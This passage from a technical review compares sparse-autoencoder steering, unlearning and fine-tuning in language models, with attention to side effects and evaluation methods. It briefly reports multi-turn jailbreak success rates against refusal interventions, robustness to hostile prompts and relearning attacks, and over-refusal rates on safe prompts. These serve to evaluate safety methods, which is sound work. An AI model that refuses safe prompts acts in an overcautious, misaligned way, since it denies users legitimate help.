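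*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs of about 65,000 features each. It distinguishes value-like features, which represent fixed information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the model sees a random string of words, then part of the string again, and must predict the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with this copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

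They zeroed each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary. After scaling each change to length one, which gives vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, they computed the average similarity between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} u_i \cdot u_k$$

If $C$ is close to 1, the feature pushes the output the same way every time. If $C$ is low, the effects may be scattered, point in opposite directions or fall into a few groups, so further tests check for these patterns.

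Consistent features were very rare. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 value-like features had enough data, and only 25 had one stable direction. The effects of another 19 percent varied within a few dimensions. Among 239 pointer-like features, counted once for each task, 3 had a stable direction and 3 more stayed within a few dimensions. Most of the others in both groups were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns.

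The pointer-like features contribute to the model's performance despite their scattered effects. In one task, the prompt pairs random trigger words with labels, and the model has to give the right label. Zeroing nine selected features of one SAE together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while zeroing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 93.6 percent on average. Several of the selected features were also active in other tasks, so removing them to change one behaviour could damage the model's general ability to use information from its prompt.

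The contrast between the two groups is less certain than the rarity of stable directions, because Hoang and colleagues selected the groups in different ways. They counted features as pointer-like if they were active in at least 90 percent of a task's examples. To find value-like features, they learned a mask for changing a city's country. In one SAE this mask selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and it's unlikely that all of them represent countries. Scaling every change to length one also gives negligible effects the same weight as large ones. The experiment only removed features, so it doesn't show how consistent the effects of strongly amplifying them would be.

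### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring side effects requires steering with each feature in many contexts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examined whether information available before steering could identify the safer features. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's direction once, at the last token of a Wikipedia passage.

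He used two measures. Stability is the average agreement between the effect $\Delta_i$ in each context and the mean effect $\bar\Delta$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|$$

Collateral spread is the average number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the effect on the output. Without the division, a feature could appear to have few side effects only because it has little effect at all.

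The predictions come from a linear model whose inputs include how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours in the dictionary, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output scores. Duan then ranked features the linear model had not seen and compared those predicted to be cleanest with those predicted to be worst, in new contexts. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

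| Model | Rank correlation, stability | Rank correlation, later features changed | Stability, cleanest and worst | Collateral spread, cleanest and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 and 0.54* | 3.49 and 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.80* | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 and 0.21 | 0.43 and 0.45* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.28* |

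(The correlations for stability use a version of the measure that also penalises effects in opposite directions.)

Correlations of this size are strong enough for making a shortlist but not for trusting a single feature. Choosing the features predicted to be cleanest reduced collateral spread by about a quarter in Llama but only 4 percent in Gemma. The best single predictor also differed between models. It was crowding among directions in GPT-2, while in Pythia and Llama a feature's direct effect on the output best predicted collateral spread. An editor would have to refit the prediction for each model and SAE.

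Stability was much lower in Gemma and Llama than in the two small models, even for the features predicted to be cleanest. This agrees with Hoang and colleagues' finding that stable directions are rare in Gemma. The number of remaining layers may explain part of the difference. Duan steered Pythia with one layer left before the output and GPT-2 with four, but steered Gemma and Llama with more than a dozen left, so the effects had more layers in which to diverge.

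These results cover only weak steering. Duan added each direction with a strength of 1, whereas the Eiffel Tower experiment needed a strength of 7 to 8, about half the length of Llama's activation vector, at nearly the same layer. Collateral spread also counts changes in features, not behaviour. Nobody has yet tested whether using features with low collateral spread would have prevented the drop in Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score.

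### Damage from prompting and fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues also gave Phi-3 Mini a system prompt telling it to be responsible and to resist repeated attempts to get around its safety instructions. Refusals rose by 11 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 12 on safe ones. Clamping the feature to 10 raised them by 32 and 35 points. Both methods thus increased the refusal rate about as much on safe prompts as on unsafe ones, but clamping reduced benchmark scores far more. It lowered MMLU by 10 points and GSM8K by 13, while the system prompt lowered MMLU by less than a point and slightly raised GSM8K.

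The system prompt caused more over-refusal on XSTest than the clamp did. It raised refusals of safe prompts from 21.6 to 55.2 percent, while the clamp raised them to 36.4 percent at 10 and 45.6 percent at 12. The results for multi-turn attacks don't show which method is more robust. O'Brien and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 33 percent against the clamp at 12, but for the system prompt they report 29 percent in one table and 71 percent in another, apparently with the same prompt.

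A third method, which makes the model's attention heads focus more on the system prompt, uses no SAE but still lowered the model's score by 12.5 points on MMLU and 13.4 on GSM8K. Changes to a model's internals can therefore damage its general abilities even when they don't involve SAE features.

Sprejer and colleagues compared Auto Steer with simply asking for the style in the prompt.

| Model and method | Requested style, out of 5 | Coherence, out of 5 | MMLU accuracy |
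|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Prompting did no measurable damage, but it also changed very little. On the larger model it raised the style score by only 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A fairer test would adjust the prompt's wording and the steering strength until both methods produced the same amount of the requested style. *AxBench* is more informative here because its overall score covers both control and quality. Prompting scored far higher than SAE features on that benchmark.

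None of these studies of steering side effects included a fine-tuned model, and the available comparisons from other tasks are mixed. Farrell and colleagues' clamp reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but disturbed ordinary text less. CorrSteer turned fewer correct MMLU answers into wrong ones than fine-tuning did for the same net gain. Direct weight edits can do severe damage when thousands accumulate, and steering a single feature has no close counterpart to this accumulation. For refusal, the missing experiment is to fine-tune Phi-3 Mini until it refuses as many unsafe prompts as the clamped model, then compare the two on safe prompts, MMLU and GSM8K.

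## How edit quality is measured

Setting two methods to the same refusal rate, as that experiment would, makes their side effects comparable. But an edit can change more than refusals and exam scores. The main studies each measured a different set of effects and combined their results in different ways, and some of their rankings depend on those choices.

### What a full test covers

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make viruses spread more easily. A full test would measure seven things:

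- Effect on the target: how many questions about the subject the edited model still answers correctly.
- Paraphrase and implied knowledge: whether it also fails when someone rewords the question, or when the answer follows from something else it knows.
- Close neighbours: whether it can still explain how vaccines work or how the body fights an ordinary infection.
- General ability: how well it does on unrelated subjects and tasks.
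- Fluency: whether it still writes readable text, including text about viruses.
- Durability: whether the knowledge stays away after fine-tuning, hostile prompts or further edits.
- Cost: the computation, data and human work involved, including any SAE that somebody had to train first.

| | Farrell and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues (DSG) | Gur-Arieh and colleagues (PISCES) | Ashuach and colleagues (CRISP) | AxBench |
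|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | WMDP | WMDP and MUSE | 50 open questions per concept | WMDP | Presence of the concept |
| Paraphrase and implied knowledge | Answer order, a few free completions | No | No | No | No |
| Close neighbours | No | MUSE only | Yes | Yes | No |
| General ability | Four MMLU subjects, loss on web text | Four MMLU subjects | MMLU | MMLU | Following the instruction |
| Fluency | No | MT-Bench | AI judge | AI judge | AI judge |
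| Durability | No | Training on the test questions | Training on related text | No | No |
| Cost | No | Partly | Operations per edit | No | Data only |

Of these five studies, only the PISCES study covers neighbours, durability and cost together. None tests implied knowledge. SCAN's tests included paraphrases of inserted facts, but not of removed knowledge.

Durability is the hardest of the seven to test well, because a weak attack makes any edit look durable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried a hostile prompt and an optimised string of characters on five concepts. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly with PISCES, RMU and ELM, so they left these attacks out of the main evaluation. Khoriaty and colleagues also failed with an attack on RMU, and attributed the failure to the attack itself. Relearning is more informative, provided that the training texts don't contain the answers. Gur-Arieh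 and colleagues combined each concept's article with related Wikipedia articles and text written by GPT-4o. They then removed every sentence that closely resembled an answer or from which a question-answering model could extract one. A manual check of 5 percent of the remaining paragraphs found no leaked answers.

### Questions that survive every answer order

Farrell and colleagues introduced a filter that keeps only the questions the unedited model answers correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answer options. When Muhamed and colleagues applied it, they kept 522 of 1,273 biosecurity questions (41 percent) but only 14 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

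The correct option appears under each letter in 6 of the 24 orders, so a model that always answers A gets 6 right. A model that guesses at random each time gets 6 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, and has almost no chance of getting all 24.

Passing the filter is good evidence that a model's answer is stable, but weaker evidence that the model knows the subject. A model may consistently prefer one option for a bad reason, such as its length, and changing the order of the options doesn't affect that preference. If the preference has nothing to do with the subject, the model will still pick the correct option about a quarter of the time, or on about 318 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions.

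The filter also excludes questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. Gemma may answer some of the 751 discarded biosecurity questions correctly in 20 of the 24 answer orders. An edit could leave that knowledge intact without affecting the score, even though someone who asked the model several times could still get the answer.

An edit can only lower the model's score on the questions that remain. This matters most for the damage check, where Muhamed and colleagues apply the same filter to MMLU. For the biosecurity edit, they keep the 305 questions that Gemma answers most reliably, so the check could miss mild damage, which would probably appear first on questions Gemma answers less reliably.

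Researchers could learn more by also asking the edited model each question in all 24 answer orders. About 6 correct answers out of 24 would suggest guessing or a fixed preference for one letter, and the letters chosen would show which. A score near 0 would mean the model consistently avoids the correct option, either because it now encodes a false answer or because it still encodes the correct one. Averaging over questions would hide this distinction, because a mix of 0s and 24s can also average 6.

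### SAEBench's unlearning score

Karvonen and colleagues turned Farrell's experiment into a test of dictionaries, with the same way of choosing and clamping features. The score comes from the setting that removes the most knowledge while keeping MMLU accuracy above 0.99. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an SAE whose features can be negative as well as positive, states this rule and subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better:

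$$U = 1 - \min_{s\,:\,A_{\text{MMLU}}(s) > 0.99} A_{\text{WMDP}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a setting of the edit, and $A$ is accuracy on the filtered questions. An edit that does nothing scores 0, and one that reduces the model to guessing scores 0.75. A score above 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean better removal, since the model would have to avoid the correct answers to reach it.

The score is useful for comparing SAEs because the editing method stays the same. It doesn't cover harmless biology, fluency or relearning. It is also a poor guide to the best edit an SAE allows, since DSG removed far more knowledge than Farrell's clamp under the same kind of limit on damage.

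Nobody has established how repeatable the score is. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six other SAEBench measures but left this one out because it needs chat models. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far two single runs must differ before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level:

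$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\,\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

For TPP with 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, and the difference necessary to tell two SAEs apart from one run was 0.083, almost as large as the score itself. RAVEL's combined score averaged 0.706, and the necessary difference was only 0.004, but for the cause score, which makes up half of the combined score, it was 0.075. The two halves must therefore have moved in opposite directions from run to run. One run is enough to compare SAEs on overall separation, but not to tell which is better at changing the target attribute.

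TPP and SCR had a worse problem. When Chanin removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained longer. When he removed the usual 10, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs he followed. He concludes that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs. His results weaken two SAEBench findings that rested partly on these tests: Matryoshka SAEs performed better, and larger dictionaries performed worse.

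He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs with three random seeds each. On several measures, including RAVEL's cause score, a different design scored best with each seed. When a study's authors train each design only once, a small improvement may be due to the seed.

### How averaging changes the ranking

Ashuach and colleagues combine five measurements into one overall score for CRISP and its competitors. If $U$ is accuracy on the WMDP questions, $R$ accuracy on related harmless subjects, $M$ accuracy on MMLU, and $F$ and $C$ the fluency and concept ratings from 0 to 2, the score is their harmonic mean:

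$$\text{Overall} = \frac{5}{\dfrac{1}{100-U} + \dfrac{1}{R} + \dfrac{1}{M} + \dfrac{1}{50F} + \dfrac{1}{50C}}$$

A harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest term. For CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B and biosecurity, the five terms are 69.07, 74.13, 60.28, 38.5 and 79, which give a harmonic mean of 60.1. For RMU, they are 65.46, 67.75, 59.5, 28 and 79, which give 52.5. Fluency is the smallest term for both methods (38.5 and 28) and accounts for most of the gap between their scores. The table shows the scores recalculated in two other ways.

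| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | CRISP | RMU | ELM | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 60.1 | 52.5 | 33.9 | 56.6 |
| Without fluency | 69.9 | 67.2 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| With removal measured down to chance | 62.3 | 53.9 | 34.1 | 0 |

Most of CRISP's lead over RMU in the overall score comes from fluency. Without it, the lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.7. Fluency belongs in the score, since a model that writes incoherently about viruses is of little use to a biology student. But a reader who sees only the overall score could easily overestimate how much better CRISP is at separating hazardous from harmless knowledge.

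In the published scores, the unedited model also ranks above RMU and ELM in all four combinations of model and subject, although it still has all the knowledge they were supposed to remove. On Gemma-2-2B and cybersecurity, it even outscores CRISP, 52.57 to 49.02, and so has the highest score.

The cause is the term $100 - U$. It gives the unedited Llama 31.7 points for the questions it happens to get wrong, and a model that guesses gets only 75. The last row of the table replaces this term with the share of above-chance accuracy that the edit removed:

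$$100 \times \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U}{U_{\text{original}} - 25}$$

An unedited model then scores 0 instead of appearing effective at removing knowledge, and complete removal scores 100. The order of the three edits stays the same.

The higher-scoring method can also change with the subject. On a Harry Potter test with Llama, RMU has an overall score of 58.0 and CRISP 53.8, because RMU's text is more fluent. On the same test with Gemma, CRISP scores 49.3 and RMU 41.6.

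Results also vary widely between concepts, so a developer who wants to remove one concept needs to know the spread as well as the average. PISCES left Gemma with an average of 14.3 percent of its original accuracy on the target concepts, but this ranged from 2.7 percent for ancient Rome to 40 percent for pornography. Relearning raised accuracy from 4.5 to 31.8 percent on Harry Potter and from 3.8 to 76.9 percent on golf. Removing guns cut the MMLU score to 84.9 percent of its original level, compared with an average of 97.2 percent over all eleven concepts.

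### One setting or the whole curve

Every method has at least one setting that controls the trade-off between removal and damage. The main DSG comparison reports one configuration per method, with a limit of 1 percent loss on MMLU. This suits a developer who has already decided how much damage is acceptable, but the results can depend on the exact limit.

With 305 MMLU questions, the limit allows three wrong answers, so a setting that produces four is excluded however much hazardous knowledge it removes. Some subjects have very few questions. One competing method scored 88.88 percent on college computer science, which matches eight correct answers out of nine. RMU and DSG appear to have made two mistakes each on MMLU, although RMU's reported score is 99.47 percent and DSG's is 99.34 percent. The scores differ because RMU's is an average of four subject scores, while DSG's matches the percentage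 correct across all 305 questions.

Plotting all the settings shows whether the result depends on the limit. Muhamed and colleagues plotted every setting that kept MMLU above 95 percent, and DSG removed more knowledge than its four closest competitors at each level of damage. This is better evidence for DSG than its lead at the 99 percent limit alone.

The plots give weaker support than the results table for CRISP's lead on cybersecurity with Llama. Ashuach and colleagues found that all three methods had similar trade-offs there between removing WMDP knowledge and keeping computer science knowledge, but the overall scores are 61.7 for CRISP, 58.9 for ELM and 52.5 for RMU. Most of CRISP's lead over RMU again comes from fluency, which the plot leaves out. On biosecurity, CRISP does better in the plots for both models.

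Curves can also mislead. Researchers usually draw them through the best points, so a method with more settings has more chances to produce a good point by luck. A two-dimensional plot can also show only two measures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine several damage measures on one axis by taking their harmonic mean, but that brings back the problem of averaging.

### Who tunes the baselines

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 100 settings per method, and Ashuach and colleagues tried 200. Both groups chose the best setting on validation questions and reported results on different questions. Using the same questions for both steps would make the chosen setting look better than it is. With 522 questions and accuracy near 30 percent, the standard error is 2 points. If 50 equally good settings had independent errors, the one with the highest score would look about 4.5 points better than it was.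 The real effect is smaller because every setting is tested on the same questions, but it grows with the number of settings.

PISCES, RMU and ELM were each tried with 100 settings, but PISCES also received effort that this count leaves out. For each concept, a person picked two to five words and then removed unsuitable features from a list, which took less than a minute. The researchers also dropped any feature whose edit significantly hurt performance on MMLU validation questions. These steps are part of PISCES and an editor would be right to use them, but RMU and ELM had no comparable step.

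The hyperparameter searches for CRISP's competitors, RMU and ELM, may have stopped too early. Each method had a case where the highest steering strength tried worked best, so a higher one might have worked better. This happened for RMU with Gemma on biosecurity, at a strength of 1,000, and for ELM with Llama on cybersecurity. CRISP's own search had the same limitation on cybersecurity, where the maximum number of features worked best.

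More importantly, Ashuach and colleagues chose settings by a geometric mean of removal, related knowledge and MMLU, but ranked the methods by a score that also included fluency. Another RMU setting might have removed slightly less and produced much more fluent text, but the search did not take fluency into account. CRISP's coherence loss partly protected its fluency at every setting.

Results for RMU vary widely between studies. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy removed, so 100 percent means the model does no better than guessing.

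| Study of Gemma-2-2B on WMDP biosecurity | Share removed by RMU | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues | 67% | At most 1%, by rule |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | 81% | None |
| Ashuach and colleagues | 91% | 3.5 points |

The comparison is rough because Muhamed and colleagues used the chat version of the model and filtered questions, and the three groups used different data and MMLU subjects. Still, a new method could look much better than RMU or only slightly better, depending on which group's version of RMU it was compared with. In all three studies, the people who tuned RMU were also presenting a method meant to outperform it. Even if they were careful, they knew their own method better and had more reason to keep improving it.

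### AI judges and small models

Multiple-choice tests can be marked automatically, but open answers and fluency need a grader, which is now usually another language model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with three graduate students on 120 answers. They used a test of whether the judge could replace a human annotator, with a small allowance in the judge's favour because the task needs little expertise. The judge had a winning rate of 0.67, meaning it did well enough to replace two of the three students. This reasonably supports using it for the simple task of deciding whether an answer matches the correct one, but the test didn't cover its ratings of coherence, which are more subjective.

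Claude Sonnet 4 wrote CRISP's coherence sentences, wrote the 100 prompts per subject for the fluency test, and graded the results. The published training sentences for biosecurity explain immune responses and vaccines, and one of the test prompts begins "Antiviral medications work by blocking". CRISP therefore trained on text similar in subject and style to the text being graded, while RMU did not. Ashuach and colleagues don't report checking the grades against human ratings.

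The fluency gap is probably not due to chance. On Llama and biosecurity, CRISP averaged 0.77 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.61, and RMU averaged 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.51. The difference of 0.21 is about 2.6 standard errors if the two sets of ratings are independent. It is unclear whether people would see the same difference. The unedited Llama, a base model, scored only 1.24 out of 2. It always chose the most likely next word, which often makes base models repeat themselves, so the test may partly measure repetition.

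The removal studies all used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers can test hundreds of settings on models this small, and public SAEs exist for them, but they contain less of the knowledge an editor would want to remove. Farrell and colleagues chose biosecurity because their models did worse on the other WMDP subjects. A model with thorough knowledge of a subject can probably produce an answer in more ways, which would make both removal and relearning harder tests. It is still unclear how feature-based edits change with model size, because the results for PISCES and the physics model suggest opposite effects.

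### Counting the cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each method needs. For RMU and ELM, they used a standard training estimate of six operations per parameter per token. For PISCES, they counted the operations needed to project all the feature directions onto the vocabulary and then rewrite the chosen MLP vectors.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, one concept | Gemma-2-2B, ten concepts |
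|---|---|---|
| PISCES | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | $5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| MEMIT | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| AlphaEdit | $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| ELM | $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| RMU | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ |

For one concept, RMU needs between five and six times as many operations as PISCES, while MEMIT needs about as many as PISCES. PISCES saves the most computation when an editor removes many concepts, because it projects the features onto the vocabulary only once. With ten concepts, RMU needs 56 times as many operations as PISCES.

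These figures exclude training the SAEs, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues say would raise the total significantly. An SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations has about 75 million weights. At six operations per weight and token, training it on 300 million tokens, the length of Chanin's shorter runs, takes about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. PISCES uses an SAE at each of the model's 26 layers, so training them all takes about $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, not counting the passes through Gemma that produce the activations. With ready-made SAEs, PISCES takes less compute than RMU from the first concept removed, but by this rough estimate, an editor who had to train the SAEs would need to remove more than a thousand concepts before PISCES took less compute overall.

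The table also omits the computation needed to search for good settings. Trying 100 settings of RMU for one concept takes about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, a hundred times the figure in the table, and then someone has to test each edited model.

Run-time edits need little computation to set up, but they add some to every token. Encoding one token with an SAE of the size above takes about 75 million operations, around 1.5 percent of what Gemma-2-2B uses. After about 37 million tokens, the encoder would have used as many operations as one RMU run. A busy service could process that many tokens in a day, but a research group might never do so.

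### A fair comparison with fine-tuning

A fair comparison would give every method the same forget set and the same retain set, including subjects close to the forgotten one, such as general biology. If one method trains on sentences that protect its fluency, the others should have them too. Each method's developers, or an independent team, would tune it with the same limits on computing time and human work, and would optimise the same score that is later used to rank the methods. The test questions would stay hidden until the tuning was over.

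The experimenters would then compare the methods at equal removal, for example where each had eliminated 50, 75 and 90 percent of above-chance accuracy. At each level they would report neighbouring subjects, general ability and fluency separately, with results from several random seeds. They would need far more questions about neighbouring subjects than most studies have used. If two edited models differ in whether they are right on 10 percent of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

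$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{n}}$$

With 100 questions this is 3.2 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 1,000 questions.

A fact should also count as removed only if the model fails several kinds of test. The experimenters would reword the questions, ask for open answers, test implied facts and, for multiple-choice questions, try all 24 orders of the four options. They would then fine-tune every edited model on the same related texts, which would not contain the answers. Fine-tuning the unedited model on those texts too would show how much of any gain comes from the extra training itself. For facts invented for the experiment, they could also test a model that never learned them.

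Other controls would show whether the SAE itself matters. CRISP is a form of fine-tuning, so the most direct test is to keep its data, LoRA matrices and tuning budget but replace the chosen features with random ones, or with dense directions computed from the same texts. For DSG, the matching controls are random clamp directions and an ordinary classifier that blocks the request.

The costs would appear as separate figures for training the SAE, searching for settings, making the edit and running the finished model. Developers could then add up the ones that apply to them. A group editing Gemma once with public SAEs has very different costs from a company that has to train its own and expects new removal requests every week.
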